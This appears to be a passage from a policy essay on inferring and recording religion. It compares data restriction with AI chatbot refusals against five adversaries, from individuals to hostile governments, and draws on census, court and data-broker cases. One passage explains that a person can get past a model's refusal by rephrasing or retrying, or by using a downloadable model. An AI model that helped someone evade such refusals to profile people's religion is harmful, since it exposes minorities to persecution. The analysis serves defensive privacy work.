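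Models, like data, can be repurposed after the project that produced them ends. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, warn that a company could reuse patient data given for clinical research, or a model trained on them, to set insurance prices or screen job applicants. They want the law to prevent such secondary use of models and anonymised training data. A classifier built to find out whether welfare schemes neglect Muslims could later help the police identify Muslims, even if the researchers had deleted the survey data used to train it.

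Predictive privacy would rule out some useful work as well as harmful work. Researchers who classify millions of names to look for discrimination rarely tell the people concerned. Whether they violate predictive privacy depends on whether their labels could lead to unequal treatment, which depends on what happens to the data afterwards.

### Restricting use

*Data Is What Data Does* (Solove, 2024) argues that special protection for sensitive categories such as religion is unworkable. No coherent theory explains which categories belong on the list, and ordinary data can easily serve as a proxy for protected data. If the law also protects data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations are breaking the law. Solove concludes that protection should be based on harm and risk instead of the nature of the data.

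The history of registers partly supports Solove. Delhi's voter lists were harmless at every election before 1984, and nobody could have predicted from the lists alone that a mob would use them. Seltzer and Anderson likewise end their article by calling numbers morally neutral and saying that what matters is how people use them.

Many companies would find rules on use more convenient than limits on collection. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2025), a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, recommends that lawmakers focus on sensitive uses, look for alternatives to consent, and require reasonable filtering of sensitive data collected by accident instead of banning it. Those recommendations could be sensible, but they would let companies keep data whose danger depends on who controls it next.

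Rules on how data may be used are weakest against the government that writes them. Solove's later work addresses this problem. *Privacy in Authoritarian Times* (2026) describes the dossiers that thousands of corporations have assembled on everyone, which governments can readily obtain. The remedies suggested on Solove's website, TeachPrivacy, include regulating data brokers and minimising the data available to authoritarian regimes. *Protecting Privacy to Combat Authoritarianism*, published by Solove's university, GW Law, adds limits on how long companies may keep data and on what they may sell or give to the government.

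These restrictions cover collection and transfer, but they are consistent with the 2024 article, which argued for protection in proportion to the risk of collecting, using and transferring data. Solove and the defenders of the empty column mainly differ over how to weigh an unlikely disaster. Suppose the chance that a hostile government takes over a country is one in a thousand each year. An official who reviews a register annually could reasonably call that negligible. Over 90 years, the time between the opening of the Dutch registers and the German invasion, the chance is 8.6 per cent. With a yearly chance of one in a hundred, the figure is about 60 per cent.

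Time limits on storage protect people less than they seem to. If phone companies may keep location records for only two years, a new government cannot use them to identify people who attended a mosque ten years ago, but it can identify people who attended in the past two years. The limit mainly protects people who have stopped going, and it leaves fewer examples for a program to learn from.

### Reasons to record or infer religion

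Discrimination is hard to prove without knowing who belongs to which group. A lender's software may treat customers of one faith worse without any data on their religion, because it relies on a proxy such as a postcode. Checking for this requires comparing how the software treats people of different religions.

France has no official data on individuals' religion, but researchers have measured religious discrimination there using fictional job applicants. In 2009 Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent French employers matching applications from two invented women of Senegalese background, Marie Diouf and Khadija Diouf. Each woman's voluntary work also hinted at her religion. Marie received positive replies to 21 per cent of her applications and Khadija to 8 per cent. The test needed no list of real Muslims, so it produced nothing a persecutor could have used to identify them.

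Data about invented people cannot show how courts or welfare offices have treated real ones. Elliott Ash, Paul Novosad and colleagues studied Indian criminal courts by using a program to infer the religion and gender of judges and defendants from their names in more than five million cases from 2010 to 2018. Overall, they found no sign that judges favoured defendants of their own religion, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. The comparison was not designed to detect whether judges of all religions treated Muslims more harshly. The court records do not state religion, so the study required either inferring it or asking people.

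An auditor can tolerate many more wrong labels than the people labelled would want in a persecutor's list. Let *p* be the share of members among the people a program flags, and *q* the share among everyone else. If the mistakes are unrelated to how people are treated, the measured gap in treatment between the two groups is the true gap between members and non-members multiplied by (*p* − *q*). With the South Asian program's results for Muslims, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9.6. With the hypothetical list that was 15.4 per cent correct, it would appear as 1.5 points. An auditor with millions of records could still detect a gap of that size, and could correct the estimate if the error rates were known.

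The assumption about mistakes often fails. An Indian Christian with a Hindu name may escape discrimination by people who infer religion from names, so a program that misses such Christians could make the average gap look too large. But the auditor needs only totals and can delete the labels once the totals are ready, so the main danger is that nobody deletes them.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wants the law to recognise the use of sensitive data to correct bias. The EU's AI Act already allows this for high-risk systems on strict conditions, including that the developer delete the data once the bias is corrected. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* does not oppose using demographic data in fairness work, but discusses what minimum conditions should govern its use. It warns that determining traits such as ethnicity or sexuality can expose people to harm, especially those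 who are already marginalised.

Some minorities want officials to count them. Seltzer and Anderson report that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable groups were among the strongest supporters of detailed questions. The figures help justify programmes against discrimination and give a group recognition. The Sikh Federation UK went to court to have "Sikh" added to the ethnic categories in the 2021 census of England and Wales, but lost. Sikhs could already choose their religion on the form, but the federation argued that public bodies rely mostly on the ethnic categories to plan services. Arab American organisations campaigned for decades for a category of their own, although customs officials had asked the Census Bureau for tables of Arab Americans by ZIP code.

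These groups know about the danger and have decided that the benefits justify it, at least under their current governments. Their leaders can misjudge the danger, and some members will disagree with them. Some groups also choose differently, as Jewish organisations did in 1957 when they opposed the American census question. A sample survey can meet some of these demands without producing a list, but it may include too few people from a small community spread across many towns for that community to appear in local figures.

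Population data have also helped to convict perpetrators. Seltzer and Anderson mention that such data were used in the trials of Nazi war criminals and at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. In one case before the Yugoslav tribunal, Helge Brunborg, Torkild Lyngstad and Henrik Urdal compared lists of people missing after Serb forces captured Srebrenica in July 1995 with the 1991 census, to check that the people had existed. They then searched post-war voter rolls for survivors and concluded that at least 7,475 people were missing or dead. The work required identified records, since totals could not have shown whether a particular missing man had later registered to vote.

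A killer's use of records can also be evidence. Seltzer and Anderson explain that proof that attackers used a data system helps to show that an atrocity was systematic and not a spontaneous riot, which matters to a charge of crimes against humanity. But prosecution comes after the deaths, and prosecutors can usually establish the victims' religion or ethnicity from families and other witnesses. Investigators have also since used DNA from mass graves to identify nearly 7,000 of the Srebrenica victims. The records were useful in court, but that is a weaker reason to keep religion in a register than a safe audit or a group's own request.

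### Five adversaries

Refusal and data restriction work against different adversaries. The table compares the two safeguards for five of them, from a single person with a grudge to a government.

| Adversary | What it needs | Which safeguard raises its costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with a public chatbot | A name or some posts, and a model that answers | Refusal, especially if the person has little skill | Indirect: tests on traits other than religion |
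| Private group building a list | Records or posts about thousands of people, and labour to read them | Refusal, combined with monitoring of accounts | AutoProfiler's costs and the Middle East Forum's database |
| Data broker | A steady supply of data from phones or shops | Data restriction | Motherboard's reports and the FTC's orders |
| Lawful agency with a subpoena | Somebody who holds the names, and a court that agrees | Data restriction, including a willingness to go to court | The cases of Penn and Barnard |
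| Hostile new government | Inherited records, its own models and people to make arrests | Data restriction, if it happened before the takeover | The Dutch, French and Belgian archives |

A person who uses a chatbot to infer someone's religion usually has a particular target, such as a neighbour or a former partner. The low precision of a national list does not matter to them, because they are asking about one person and often already suspect the answer. Restricting data does little to stop them, because many of the target's posts are public and a neighbour's name is on the doorbell.

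A refusal can therefore make a difference, but a determined person can rephrase the question. If a model refuses 90 per cent of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting an answer. The true figure should be lower because real attempts are not independent. A model that recognises the purpose of one question will probably recognise it in the next. A person with some skill can use a downloadable model instead. This is the least certain of the five judgements, because nobody has measured how often current models decline to infer religion from text.

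A private group profiling as many people as the Middle East Forum's files covered would pay about $3,200 at AutoProfiler's rate, while one employee working by hand would need about three years. A supplier can take away much of that saving by refusing, because it can notice thousands of similar requests from one customer even if each looks harmless. But the group could switch to a downloadable model and accept more mistakes, which would add much less than three years' work.

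Restricting data is awkward against such groups because they draw on company registrations, property records and charities' tax returns, which are public so that citizens can check on the powerful. Keeping membership lists and photographs of congregations off the internet would help more. Unlike a hostile government, a private group has to obey the courts. In Europe, a right like the one Wachter and Mittelstadt propose could force it to justify labelling somebody an Islamist, though the group would probably claim that free expression protected the label.

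A data broker needs no language model to identify Muslims if it can buy the locations of people who use a prayer app. Refusal by AI companies hardly affects this business, which depends on a continuing supply of data. The FTC's orders cut off some of the supply from the brokers they named. Before those orders, in December 2020, Apple and Google told developers to remove X-Mode's tracking software from their apps or lose their place in the app stores. This was also a refusal by companies, but it worked by restricting data. A user who deleted Muslim Pro protected only one phone, while the ban reached every app in the stores that contained X-Mode's software.

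A lawful agency with a subpoena does not need to infer anyone's religion when an employer or a congregation already has a list. Whether the agency gets the list can depend on the holder's willingness to resist, as the contrast between Penn and Barnard showed. Rules on use should work best against such an agency because it has to give a court its reasons, but a judge may accept them, as the first judge in the Penn case did. An institution cannot be ordered to hand over a list it does not have, so the simplest protection is not to keep membership lists it does not need.

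A court could also order an AI company to disclose the conversations of a user who had asked how to tell his parents that he had left Islam. The model's refusal to guess people's religion would not protect him from that disclosure.

A hostile new government can order suppliers to cooperate, ignore limits on use and run its own models. Suppliers that refuse may delay it and deprive it of the best commercial systems. Restricting data before the takeover hinders it more, because it cannot immediately recover deleted location histories, labels from old audits or models trained to recognise a minority. It would have to order people to register, as the Germans did in France and Belgium. The archives clearly show that occupiers used existing records when they had them, but not how many people would have survived without those records.

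### Where both safeguards fail, and where one covers for the other

Restrictions on data and refusals by AI systems both fail against a hostile government when a minority has distinctive names. The government needs names in its population register, so no realistic restriction on data would remove them. A name classifier has no built-in refusals and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the government would not need an AI company's cooperation.

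The two safeguards give much better protection to people whose names do not stand out, such as Indian Christians with Hindu names. To find them, a government would need other data, such as phone locations or private messages, and a model good enough to interpret it. Deleting the data removes that evidence, and withholding the best models makes any remaining data harder to use. Both measures would also protect secret converts. They do little for a community that everybody in town already knows, as the experience of Jews in Lens suggests.

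When information is already public, a chatbot's refusal can offer some protection that data restriction cannot. A man who wrote about his faith under his own name ten years ago cannot withdraw every copy, but a chatbot that declines to search for and profile him still makes it harder for a stranger to do so. Data restriction helps where refusal fails, because even a downloaded model that answers every question cannot infer anything from a location history that no longer exists.

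Refusal also leaves a problem that only data restriction can solve, because the company may still hold the names. If an AI company catches a customer compiling a list of Muslims, the conversations it keeps as evidence may include the names on the list. The company could delete the names and keep a record of the ban and the reason for it. But it would lose evidence that might help it recognise the same customer under a new account, and investigators might want the names to warn the people on the list.
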